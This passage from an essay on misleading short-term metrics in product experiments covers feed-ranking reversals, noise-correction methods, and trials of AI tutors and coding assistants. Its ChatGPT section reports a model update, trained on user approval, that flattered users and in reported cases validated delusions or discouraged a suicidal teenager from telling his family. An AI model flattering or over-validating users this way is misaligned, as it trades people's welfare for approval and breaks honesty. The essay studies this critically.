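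The absence of harmful launches also doesn't rule out a harm rate of a few percent, because the index would have launched only about 90 of the 1,098 arms. If 3.3% of such launches were harmful, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none among 90. At that rate, a firm that launched 1,000 changes a year would release about 33 harmful ones.

Netflix's comparison was easier in one respect than the problem most firms face, because the 63-day average includes the 14 days used to predict it. The researchers had therefore already observed 22% of the outcome when they made the prediction. A firm that wants to predict how users will fare in month six has not yet observed any of that outcome.

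### The case for simple surrogates

Specialists who run such tests are fairly confident in short-term results. Most participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe did not think that reversals of sign were a common problem. They agreed that reversals are probably overrepresented in published work because they make more interesting papers. Microsoft reported in 2012 that it could not find any experiment in which a significant effect had later become a significant effect in the opposite direction. Google found that the short-term effect was usually a reasonable guide to at least the direction of the long-term effect.

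The size of an effect changes more often than its direction. Pinterest tested badges that raised the number of daily users by 7% at first but by only 2.5% in the long run. An effect can also grow. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes a Facebook test of a feed that showed posts in roughly chronological order. Time spent on Facebook had fallen by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test ended. In both cases, a firm that looked only at the direction of the early effect would have made the right choice.

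The workshop's participants also found it hard to improve on a plain autosurrogate, such as using the effect on visits this week as a guide to the effect on visits this year. They mostly meant that the autosurrogate led to the same decisions as the long-term result, which is easier to achieve than an accurate estimate of the effect's size. An elaborate index may predict a little better, but managers stop trusting it if nobody can explain why it moved.

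A biased surrogate can pass this easier test. An index that always predicts twice the true effect, for example, will still show which versions are beneficial and which of two versions is better, so a firm that only needs to choose between them will choose correctly. Two organizations at the workshop had built indices from observational records and found that effects on the index were highly correlated with long-term effects. But when Pandora, a music-streaming service, ran a 21-month test of how many advertisements to play, its analysts tried many ways of estimating the long-term effect from observational data, and the estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

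Participants named several situations in which a simple autosurrogate may do badly. A one-week test has no obvious equivalent of a metric like "active at least once a month". A travel site's customers book too rarely for a week of bookings to be informative. This month's revenue is a poor guide to later revenue if the firm can raise short-term revenue by annoying its users. They also distrusted autosurrogates for new products and for radical changes to existing ones. A coding assistant that stops asking for confirmation would probably count as a radical change.

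### Which tests run long enough to count

All these judgements rest on tests that firms chose to continue, which are not typical. Teams usually end a test early if its effect is very large in either direction, so the tests that run for months tend to have moderate effects, apart from holdouts that firms reserve for their most important changes. Firms are especially quick to stop a version that is obviously bad, so they know much more about how early gains develop than about how early losses do. Anyone who uses the resulting surrogate to judge a harmful change has to assume that it works as well for losses as for gains.

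Long tests are also scarce. To learn an index entirely from experiments, a firm needs at least as many long experiments as the index has surrogates, and many firms have too few relevant ones. Firms with a handful can check an existing index against them, but the check could easily miss a serious error. Sigerson and colleagues themselves say that there is little systematic public evidence on how effects change over time. The claim that reversals are rare therefore rests mostly on professional experience, much of it from tests that lasted only a few months.

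Data from the delivery company DoorDash support the participants' view that a surrogate works only for one class of changes. In *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026), Hartog, Lei and colleagues studied 196 DoorDash experiments, many of which tracked several outcomes. For each of about 1,000 outcomes, they found the 50 others whose treatment effects had developed most similarly in the first weeks. They tested whether early effects predicted late ones in the same way in this group as in the rest of the data. In about 77% of cases, the relationship between early and late effects differed by a statistically significant amount.

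The DoorDash data also contradict the assumptions behind the ordinary surrogate index. If those assumptions held and the relations were linear, the same rule should predict both the average outcome on day 55 from its values in the first three weeks and the treatment effect on day 55 from the early effects. Hartog and colleagues compared the rule for outcomes with the rule for effects and found that they differed (p ≈ 0.00002). They recommend predicting late effects directly from early effects, using only the past experiments that most resemble the new one. In their data, this was more accurate than predicting the outcomes of the two groups and subtracting.

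### When the effect changed direction

The workshop's participants thought reversals were most likely in three areas: changes to the quality or relevance of content, aggressive charging in games, and some pricing tests. The best-documented cases involve content and notifications.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removes some quality scores from its feed ranking | Impressions up about 0.4% after one month | Activity lower after two years |
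| YouTube demotes "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the holdout group after three months |
| Facebook sends fewer notifications | Use of Facebook falls at first | Use is higher after a year |
| Bing deliberately worsens its search results | Users put more effort into refining searches | Users come back less often |

Facebook ranks posts partly by how likely a user is to click, comment or share, and partly by scores for the post's quality. In an experiment it called the minimal integrity holdout, it removed some of the quality scores for a random group of users. These users saw slightly more posts than other users after a month, but were less active after two years. According to Cunningham and colleagues, most of the impact came from the scores that penalized clickbait and "ad farms", which are sites that exist mainly to show advertisements.

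A likely explanation is that misleading headlines attract clicks immediately but make users slightly less inclined to return to the feed later. Many participants in the earlier workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe had found that low-quality posts attracted more engagement than good ones on their platforms. When a firm removes a quality score, engagement will therefore often rise at once, while any loss of interest in the product takes longer to appear. For this change, the short-term effect on activity was the opposite of the long-term effect, so an autosurrogate would have made removing the scores look beneficial.

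The evidence on this holdout is second-hand. The one-month figure comes from an internal Facebook document and the two-year result from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz, and Cunningham and colleagues don't give the size of the later decline. Facebook's ranking system also presumably changed a lot during those two years. The result is still important because it took so long to appear. Netflix's comparison ended after 63 days, so it could not have shown a later reversal.

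YouTube's reversal was much faster. Watch time fell when YouTube demoted low-quality videos, then recovered and overtook the holdout group's some time between the third week and the end of the third month. A platform that runs its more important tests for three months would have made the right decision, but it might have abandoned the change if it had stopped after two weeks.

Notifications bring some people back to an app immediately, so sending fewer reduces visits at first. Facebook tested sending fewer for a year, and app use slowly rose above the comparison group's. Analytics at Meta's *Notifications* (2023) attributes the gain to less disruption, which made people more satisfied and more inclined to open the app unprompted. In the short test, Facebook could count every visit that a notification produced, but most of the annoyance had not yet affected people's habits.

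As in the earlier example of a worsening search engine, users in Bing's test came back less often because they gradually lost confidence in it. The damage was deliberate, so the test shows that such a reversal can happen but not how often ordinary changes cause one.

A reversal can also come from the failure of transitivity that VanderWeele describes, without clickbait or annoyance. Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues give a hypothetical example in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023). Suppose a streaming service's new design adds ten minutes of viewing a day for the 90% of subscribers who would never cancel, and removes five minutes for the 10% who are thinking about it. Average viewing rises by 8.5 minutes, but cancellations also rise.

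### How people learn to ignore advertisements

People who see many poor ads learn to stop looking at ads, which the advertising industry calls ad blindness. If a search engine adds more ads to each page, clicks on them will probably rise at first, but some of that gain disappears as users learn to skip them. Google ran long experiments on its search page to measure this learning and the opposite effect, in which people who see better ads learn to pay more attention to them.

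What users have learned is hard to separate from the immediate effect of having more advertisements on the page. One solution is to show two random groups different numbers of advertisements for some weeks and then show both groups the same pages. Suppose one group has seen two advertisements per page and the other four, and both now see two. If the first group clicks on 3.0% of them and the second on 2.7%, people who saw the extra advertisements have learned to click 10% less often.

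Google found that a simple exponential curve described the effects of such tests well. The effect grows quickly at first and then levels off:

effect at time *t* = L × (1 − 2^(−*t*/*h*))

L is the final effect, and *h* is the half-life, the time the effect takes to reach half of L. The workshop's participants estimated that the effect of ranking changes on the number of daily social media users has a half-life of around one month. If those effects follow the same curve, a two-week test would show about 29% of the final effect, and a three-month test about 88%.

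A firm that knows the half-life can therefore multiply its two-week result by about 3.4 to estimate the final effect. It can't safely estimate the half-life from those two weeks, because many different curves fit the early data. A final loss of 2% with a half-life of one month and a final loss of 10% with a half-life of nearly six months would both produce a loss of about 0.6% after two weeks. The method works best for changes the firm has studied for a long time. Even then, effects may develop slowly. Google found that learned effects on mobile phones were still growing after many weeks, and at Pandora the effects of extra advertising after one year could be more than double those after two months.

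### Shared noise between short and long effects

A platform with many completed long tests can use them to learn how well a surrogate predicts the long-term outcome. An analyst plots each test's effect on the long-term outcome against its effect on the surrogate and fits a line through the points. A simple regression of this kind can be badly biased, even though randomization within each test seems to avoid the usual confounding.

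Suppose a streaming service runs 1,000 tests of new versions that change nothing. In some tests, the group with the new version will by chance include slightly more people with plenty of free time. Those people watch more this week and are also more likely to keep their subscription, so the test will show small positive effects on both. In other tests, chance will make both effects negative. On a chart of all 1,000 tests, viewing will appear to predict retention, even though none of the new versions affected either. Sigerson and colleagues note that analysts can see this by randomly reshuffling who received which version in past tests.

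The estimated short-term and long-term effects come from the same users, so they share the same luck. Statisticians call this correlated measurement error. In *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (2024), Bibaut, Chou and colleagues express it as a formula for tests that each have *n* users, split equally between two versions:

covariance of estimated effects = covariance of true effects + (4/*n*) × covariance across users

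The last term biases the estimated slope. It shrinks as each test includes more users, but running more tests doesn't reduce it. A firm with 10,000 small tests will therefore get a very precise but biased estimate.

Clickbait again provides an example. Suppose that across many tests, the true effects on clicks have a variance of 1, and their covariance with the true effects on purchases is −0.5. The true slope is then −0.5, because versions that attract more clicks reduce purchases. Among individual users, however, people who click more also buy more. Suppose the resulting noise adds 3 to the variance and 2 to the covariance:

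estimated slope = (−0.5 + 2) / (1 + 3) = +0.375

The firm would conclude that clicks lead to purchases and would reward teams for the very changes that reduce them.

The bias can be large even in very big tests. Bibaut, Chou and colleagues used 96 Netflix comparisons to estimate the slope between a short-term and a long-term metric, first with 15 million users per experiment and then with a random subset of one million. The slope was about 50% steeper in the smaller samples. The versions and their true effects were the same in both estimates, so the extra steepness came from noise.

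### Splitting each experiment

One remedy is to divide the users of every test at random into two halves, A and B. The new version has the same true effect in both halves, but the luck in one half is independent of the luck in the other. The analyst takes the effect on the surrogate from half A and the effect on the long-term outcome from half B. If S and Y are these estimated effects, measured from their averages across tests, the slope is

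slope = sum of (S_A × Y_B) / sum of (S_A × S_B)

Both sums run over all the tests. In the clickbait example, the noise no longer contributes, on average, to the top or bottom of the fraction. The top averages −0.5 per test and the bottom averages 1, so the estimate is close to the true slope of −0.5. The bottom has to use both halves as well, because otherwise the noise in S would inflate it and pull the slope towards zero.

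Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024) explain why this works in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*. If we multiply two averages taken from the same *n* people, the expected result is the product of the true averages plus the covariance of the two measurements divided by *n*. The covariance term disappears if the averages come from different people.

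The jackknife, or jackknife instrumental variables estimation, applies the same idea without giving up half of the data. For each user, it calculates the effect on the surrogate from everybody else in the test and pairs it with that user's own long-term outcome, so no user's chance variation enters both numbers. An instrument is something that changes the surrogate, is unrelated to hidden traits such as free time, and affects the outcome only through the surrogate. Here the instrument is the random assignment in each test.

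Calculating this for every user in thousands of tests can be very slow. Bibaut and colleagues' 2023 paper describes a version that divides each test's users into a few groups, such as five, and needs only the averages for each group, which platforms can easily store.

A third correction estimates the noise and subtracts it. A platform can measure how clicks and purchases vary together across all its users, divide by the size of each test, and subtract the result from the covariance of the estimated effects. Netflix uses this method to develop proxy metrics. In its 96 comparisons, the correction reduced the median bias by about 63%, although the researchers had to use their own corrected estimate from the full-sized tests as the true value. Unlike the jackknife, subtraction assumes that the noise is similar in every test.

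The same shared luck may have inflated some of the results described earlier. At Netflix, the 14-day prediction and the 63-day result came from the same members, so a group that happened to contain more keen viewers would have looked successful in both. Hartog and colleagues assume that DoorDash's tests are large enough for noise among users to be negligible, and they judge their method against late effects measured on the same customers as the early ones. Predicting from half of the users and checking on the other half would be a fairer test. Netflix has since used this kind of splitting to compare rules for choosing what to launch (Chou, Gray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*).

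None of these corrections can detect a direct effect in a new test. If some past versions also affected the outcome directly, the corrected slope still measures how much the surrogate affects the outcome, provided those direct effects were unrelated to the effects on the surrogate. Even a perfect analysis of the coding assistant's past tests would miss the 3 points of slow damage in the earlier example.

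### Outcomes that nearly every user produces

Facebook, YouTube and Bing could discover these reversals because the late outcome was common. On each day of the test, a platform can record whether each member of a holdout group visited the site and how many minutes they watched. With enough users, it can therefore detect a change of less than half a percent and see whether it persists.

Tests provide far less information about a rare harm. Suppose a firm has run 20 long tests of its coding assistant, each with 100,000 users per version, and the assistant destroys the files of one user in 10,000, or about 10 users per version. If the versions typically raise or lower that rate by 20%, the true difference is about 2 cases, while chance alone typically produces a difference of 4 or 5. Even an early measurement that tracked the true differences perfectly would have a correlation of only about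 0.4 with the observed ones. With 20 tests, a correlation that weak can't be reliably distinguished from chance, even though the firm would have followed four million people for as long as the damage takes to appear.

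## The April 2025 ChatGPT update: approval ratings and user welfare

In April 2025, OpenAI tested an update to ChatGPT on a small number of users, who liked it. The company released the update to everyone, then began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. Clickbait on Facebook had similarly attracted users at first and probably put them off later. But OpenAI had also trained the model on users' approval before using approval to judge the update, which made approval a much worse guide to whether the update was good for users.

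### The decision to launch

The update changed GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default language model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before the launch. The offline evaluations, in which staff score a model's outputs on fixed sets of tasks without live users, covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The safety evaluations mostly concerned harm by malicious users but also included questions about suicide and health. No evaluation in the launch process tracked sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them excessively.

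OpenAI then ran an A/B test that compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between two answers shown side by side, and how people used the product. These results were good, and so were most of the offline evaluations. The only warning came from expert testers, employees who spend time talking to each new model. Some of them felt that this model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update despite their concerns because the users in the test had responded well.

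*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had made many candidate updates and A/B tested the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety. Four employees said users preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI's account mentions usage patterns but not this result, and neither account gives the size of the effect or the length of the test.

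The Times also describes a clearer warning than OpenAI does. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. According to the Times, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

The release reached all users on Friday, April 25. Complaints began at once, and late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives in every conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

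### Training on the surrogate

OpenAI trains ChatGPT with reinforcement learning, in which software scores the model's responses and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial separately, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

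A simplified example shows how this could happen. Let Q be the usefulness of an answer and F the amount of flattery in it. Suppose the main reward is Q − 0.5F, while users' approval is Q + F, because they like both. If the developers add approval with a weight of *w*, then

total reward = (Q − 0.5F) + *w*(Q + F) = (1 + *w*)Q + (*w* − 0.5)F

Training discourages flattery when *w* is below 0.5 and encourages it when *w* is above 0.5. Suppose *w* starts at 0 and two changes each add 0.3. Either change alone gives flattery a weight of −0.2, but together they give it a weight of 0.1. Testing each change separately would not reveal the problem.

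Suppose a user's welfare is Q − 2F, so that flattery does harm. In past answers, usefulness had a variance of 1, flattery had a variance of only 0.04, and the two were uncorrelated. Approval then looks like an excellent surrogate, because its correlation with welfare is about 0.84 and each extra point of approval goes with about 0.88 extra points of welfare.

A model that already answers well has little room to become more useful, but it can easily add praise. Suppose training raises Q by 0.1 and F by 0.5. Approval rises by 0.6, and a surrogate index fitted to past answers would predict that welfare rises by about 0.53, but it falls by 0.9. Approval used to usually reflect a useful answer, and training has changed the main reason for approval. Hartog and colleagues point out that the surrogacy and comparability assumptions both require the relation between early and late outcomes to stay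 the same, and optimization can change that relation even if it held perfectly in the past.

The workshop participant's example of sending notifications every seven days, which Sigerson and colleagues call "metric gaming", works in the same way. Suppose 40% of users return on the seventh day without a reminder, and 60% of them are still active on day 60, compared with 10% of everyone else, so 30% of all users are active on day 60. Now suppose a notification brings back half of the people who would have stayed away, but only for that day. The share of users returning on the seventh day rises from 40% to 70%. The earlier relation between return and later activity would predict that 45% will be active on day 60, but the actual figure is still 30%.

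Reminders of this kind don't change the long-term outcome, but flattery could make it worse. Sigerson and colleagues suggest that predicting long-term effects may be a similar problem for chatbots, where the changes are to the model or system prompt rather than to a ranking algorithm.

OpenAI's A/B test could not correct the mistake, because it measured approval again. Randomly assigning the model to new users would show whether it had learned to please only the people whose ratings it was trained on, but not whether it pleased people by flattering them, because the new users probably enjoy flattery just as much. If the Times is right that HH stood out among several candidates for its ratings and return visits, OpenAI also used approval a third time, to choose which version to launch. Each use favoured the more flattering model. The test was still sound evidence that users liked HH, but much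 weaker evidence that HH was good for them.

### Was it a surrogate paradox?

There is good evidence that HH improved the surrogate, as a surrogate paradox requires, because OpenAI measured approval in a randomized comparison.

Approval plausibly goes with better outcomes in most cases. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a user who asks for a recipe or help with code can often tell whether the answer worked. The link is much less certain for personal advice, since a user may learn only months later whether it was wise to leave a job or cut off a friend. OpenAI has not published any comparison of users' ratings with their later welfare.

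The weakest part of the case for a surrogate paradox is the evidence that HH made users worse off. OpenAI did not measure welfare in the A/B test, and it withdrew HH too soon to measure any late effect. The complaints after the launch came from users Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe as the company's most vocal, who may be quite unlike the average user. Most people may have liked HH while a minority hated it, and its effect on everyone's welfare may have been small. So the update was probably a case of a misleading surrogate, but nobody has shown that it was a surrogate paradox.

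The sycophancy was also easier to detect than a delayed harm, because it was present in HH's answers before the launch, while any harm to users might have taken months to appear. According to the Times, OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022. Such a test would have shown OpenAI why approval had risen, though it would not have measured welfare.

### Crises without a comparison group

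Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Some of the conversations are disturbing regardless of what happened afterwards. ChatGPT told an accountant that he was living in a computer simulation. When a teenager talked about suicide, it discouraged him from telling his family about his intentions. He later took his own life, and his parents sued OpenAI.

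These records are good evidence of how the chatbot behaved, and they make it plausible that its answers deepened some people's crises. They can't show how the same people would have fared with a less agreeable chatbot or with none. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. If one in 5,000 of them has a first psychotic episode each year for reasons unrelated to chatbots, about 2,000 would have one every week, and some of them would be talking to ChatGPT at the time. But reporters can find only the cases they hear about, so the true number of crises is probably far higher than 50.

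The cases are even weaker evidence about HH. Most users had HH for only a few days, while the reported crises occurred throughout the spring and summer. The teenager had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March. OpenAI replaced HH with a version from late March called GG, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. An A/B test of HH against GG would therefore have compared two sycophantic versions, and even a perfect measurement would have shown only the difference in welfare between them.

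After releasing GPT-5, a less validating model, OpenAI analyzed conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, which would be about 560,000 people. This figure includes people who were already ill and has no comparison group, so it is not an estimate of harm. Altman described those at risk as a very small percentage of users in fragile mental states. Mental health professionals told the Times that that description may understate the danger, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people may be prone to delusional thinking.

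The figure suggests that ChatGPT had enough users for OpenAI to measure this harm in a randomized test. If 0.07% of users showed such signs with one version, a test would need roughly 600,000 users per version for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 0.084%, an increase of one-fifth. That is about a tenth of one percent of ChatGPT's weekly users at the time. But OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, so even a very large A/B test would not have measured this harm. A test would also have to run long enough for beliefs to change, and researchers would need to check that the signs in conversations correspond to actual illness.

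### A month with a chatbot

OpenAI had already helped to run a randomized study of users' welfare. In the autumn of 2024, its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). The participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

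The assigned conditions had no significant effects on these outcomes. People who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. But the researchers did not randomize the amount of use, so this may be another case of confounding. Loneliness may lead people to talk to a chatbot more.

This result and the Times's report about HH don't together establish that HH made people worse off. The report gives a randomized effect on usage, that HH brought people back more often, while the finding that heavier users were worse off is only a correlation across users. Inferring harm by combining them is the same mistake that makes an observational surrogate index unreliable. Extra visits to a flattering chatbot might do much more harm than the correlation suggests, or none at all.

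Despite its null result, the trial could easily have missed small effects, which could matter a great deal across hundreds of millions of users. If about 330 people used each of the three modes, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations between two of them, or a somewhat smaller difference after adjusting for how people felt at the start. At OpenAI's rate of 0.07%, the expected number of participants with signs of psychosis or mania would be less than one. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it could not show whether using one was better or worse than using none. It also ended months before OpenAI built HH.

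One idea from the study was to encourage people in very long sessions to take a break. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some people at OpenAI considered the study too small and not rigorously designed, and that the company adopted the idea only months later, after reports of severe harm to some users. The criticism was partly fair, but it was a reason to run a larger trial. OpenAI could easily have run a randomized test of the break reminder, which would have provided the evidence that the study lacked.

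### Preferring the worse advice

Some experiments outside OpenAI have measured both approval and a possible harm in the same randomized comparison. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested 11 leading language models on requests for personal advice and descriptions of harmful acts. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Given 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum, all by writers whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

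They then ran three preregistered experiments, with the analysis fixed in advance, on 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a conflict taken from the same forum and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the readers who had judged it wrong. In the third, people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers set the chatbot to be either sycophantic or not, and the sycophantic version endorsed users about as often as commercial systems do.

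The table shows the estimated effects of sycophantic replies, in points on a seven-point scale, with the approximate percentage changes in brackets.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.07 (62%) | −1.34 (−28%) |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply described as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 (43%) | −1.04 (−21%) |
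| Real conflict, discussed in a live chat | 800 | +1.03 (25%) | −0.49 (−10%) |

People still rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted their source more and were more willing to use it again. In the paper's preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported a 9% difference in rated quality in both the first experiment and the live chat. An A/B test that recorded only ratings and intended return visits would therefore have favoured the version that left people less willing to apologize or change their behaviour.

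Changing the style of the reply, or telling people that it came from a person rather than an AI, made no significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. A firm therefore probably can't remove the effect by making its chatbot sound less friendly or labelling its answers more clearly. People who considered the adviser more objective were more strongly affected, which is worrying because many people consult chatbots for an outside opinion.

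These experiments are the best evidence that approval and welfare can move in opposite directions, but they measured only what people intended to do after a single interaction, not whether they apologized or how the relationship was going three months later. The effects were smaller for real conflicts than for imagined ones. No outside judge had decided who was at fault in the live chats, so some people may have been right to feel more confident. Each experiment compared two kinds of reply and included no group without advice, so part of the difference could come from frank replies making people more conciliatory. That would matter little to a firm choosing between two versions, since it needs only the difference between them.

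In an exploratory analysis in their preprint, Cheng and colleagues also looked for a mechanism and found that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view. A developer could count how often a chatbot's replies do either, without waiting for any outcome. This count might be a useful proxy metric, although a model trained to raise it could learn to add a token sentence about the other person and still flatter the user.

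### Blocking a launch when the numbers look good

After the rollback, OpenAI admitted it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In its fuller account, it said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and would treat behaviour problems, including unreliability and deception, as possible reasons to stop a launch. It committed to blocking launches on the basis of proxy measurements or qualitative signals even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates before release.

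OpenAI probably would not have released HH if it had listened to its expert testers, as it has since committed to do. But a tester's unease is also a surrogate, and one correct warning doesn't show how often such warnings are right. OpenAI could find out by recording testers' judgements before every launch and comparing them with later results, including for launches the testers approved. In its account, OpenAI sets no threshold for how much tester concern or sycophancy would block a release.

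The Times reports several later improvements. GPT-5 was less validating, and researchers at Stanford and the non-profit Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI also began searching conversations for talk of suicide and self-harm, which gave it some of the information missing from the April A/B test. But in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, warned employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Such a target rewards teams for any change that brings people back, whether it makes the chatbot more useful or more flattering.

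Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should offer an optional version of their chatbots optimized for users' long-term well-being. They propose measuring delayed outcomes such as regret and progress towards a person's goals. Current training relies on immediate preferences largely because these are plentiful and easy to collect, whereas a later improvement in someone's life is hard to trace to any one answer. They also cite research in which people readily took personal advice from AI systems but did not become happier as a result.

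Measuring outcomes later would help, but developers could still optimize a chatbot for the later measurement. If they trained it on how satisfied users were after three months, it could learn to persuade people that its advice had worked. A user who never apologized to a friend might report no regret because the chatbot had assured them that the friend was to blame. To guard against this, a firm could ask a random sample of users about specific events, such as whether they are still in touch with the friend. It could also keep the answers out of training and out of the choice between candidate versions. Teams would still learn over time which changes did well on the survey, so the firm would have to replace the questions occasionally.

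## AI tutors and coding assistants: better performance now, weaker skill later

Since users can give high ratings to an assistant that flatters them, a firm might prefer to judge it by how well people perform while using it. This is more objective, but an assistant can raise performance by doing part of the task, while the person learns less than they would have alone. A trial at a secondary school in Turkey measured both effects in the same students.

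### Practice with GPT-4, then an exam without it

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, describes a randomized trial with nearly 1,000 students in the autumn term of 2023. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the paper in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. About fifty classes each had four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, then the students worked through practice problems and took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam question closely resembled a practice problem.

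The researchers randomly assigned classes to one of three kinds of practice. Control classes used their notes and textbook. GPT Base classes could also ask questions in a chat window that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and worked much like ChatGPT. GPT Tutor classes had the same window, but the model's prompt included the correct solutions, teachers' advice on common mistakes, and an instruction to give hints instead of answers.

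The table gives average scores out of 100. For the two chatbots, it adds the estimated effect to the control average.

| | Practice, with any help allowed | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and had no detectable effect on exam scores. The 95% confidence interval for the exam effect runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 2, so the safeguards probably prevented most of the harm, but a small loss remains possible.

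A school that looked only at practice scores would have ranked both chatbots far above the textbook and been wrong about the direction of GPT Base's effect on exam scores. With the exam as the outcome, this meets VanderWeele's definition of the surrogate paradox if students with higher practice scores also tend to do better in the exam. They very likely do, since students' previous grades strongly predicted both. The evidence is much better than for the April 2025 ChatGPT update because the researchers measured the surrogate and the outcome in the same randomized comparison.

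However, the students took each exam within minutes of the practice. The trial shows that they learned less in a session with GPT Base, but not that they still knew less at the end of the year.

### The same score, less learning

Suppose a student's exam score is always 4 points higher than the percentage of practice problems the student solved alone. A student who solves 28% with a textbook will score 28 in practice and 32 on the exam. A student with GPT Base might solve 23% alone and copy the answers to another 19%, scoring 42 in practice and 27 on the exam. These practice and exam scores match the averages of the two groups in Turkey, but the split between solved and copied problems is invented.

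A surrogate index learned from the control classes would add 4 points to any practice score. It would predict an exam score of 46 for the GPT Base student, who scored 42 in practice, but that student's exam score is 27, which is 19 points lower. The surrogacy assumption fails because the chatbot user copied some of the practice answers, so the same practice score goes with a lower exam score than it does for a textbook user.

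Learning the index from chatbot users instead would help only if the next chatbot worked the same way. Among GPT Base students, the exam score was 15 points below the practice score. Applying that rule to GPT Tutor, we would predict an exam score of about 49, but the actual average was about 32. The relation between assisted and unassisted scores depends on the kind of help the assistant gives, which a new version is likely to change.

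Bastani and colleagues found good evidence that students were copying. When the researchers repeatedly asked GPT Base for the answer to each practice problem, it was right only 51% of the time. Its mistakes in reasoning lowered students' practice scores but had no detectable effect on their answers to the matching exam questions. If students had studied the faulty solutions, some of the mistakes would probably have reappeared in the exam. Most GPT Base users simply asked for the answer, while GPT Tutor users increasingly tried the problem first or asked for help with a step.

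Asking the students would not have revealed the problem either. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less than the control group, and those with GPT Tutor wrongly believed they had done better in the exam.

### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a similar experiment with 52 programmers. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research on a fellowship there. Participants had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. A randomly chosen half could use a chat assistant that was able to write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

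The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. The paper reports this as a 17% difference, although 4.15 out of 27 is about 15%. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.010), but with only 26 people in each group, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.3, so the true effect could be modest or very large.

Average completion times did not differ significantly. Everyone with the assistant finished both programs, while four people in the control group ran out of time. A firm that used task completion as its surrogate would have seen a slight advantage for the assistant, which could easily be due to chance. It would not have seen that people with the assistant understood the library less well.

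The gap was widest on debugging questions, probably because the control group had run into more errors and had to fix them. Programmers need debugging skill to check AI-written code, so an assistant could weaken their ability to catch its mistakes. The effect may not be limited to beginners, since the control group did better on average at every level of experience. More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, although Anthropic describes them as mostly junior engineers.

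The seven participants who asked the assistant only conceptual questions averaged 65% on the quiz, compared with 39% for the four who had it write all their code. These groups are very small, and because participants chose how to use the assistant, the first group may have been keener to learn. A fairer test would randomly assign people to an assistant that explains or one that writes code, much as the Turkish trial compared GPT Tutor with GPT Base.

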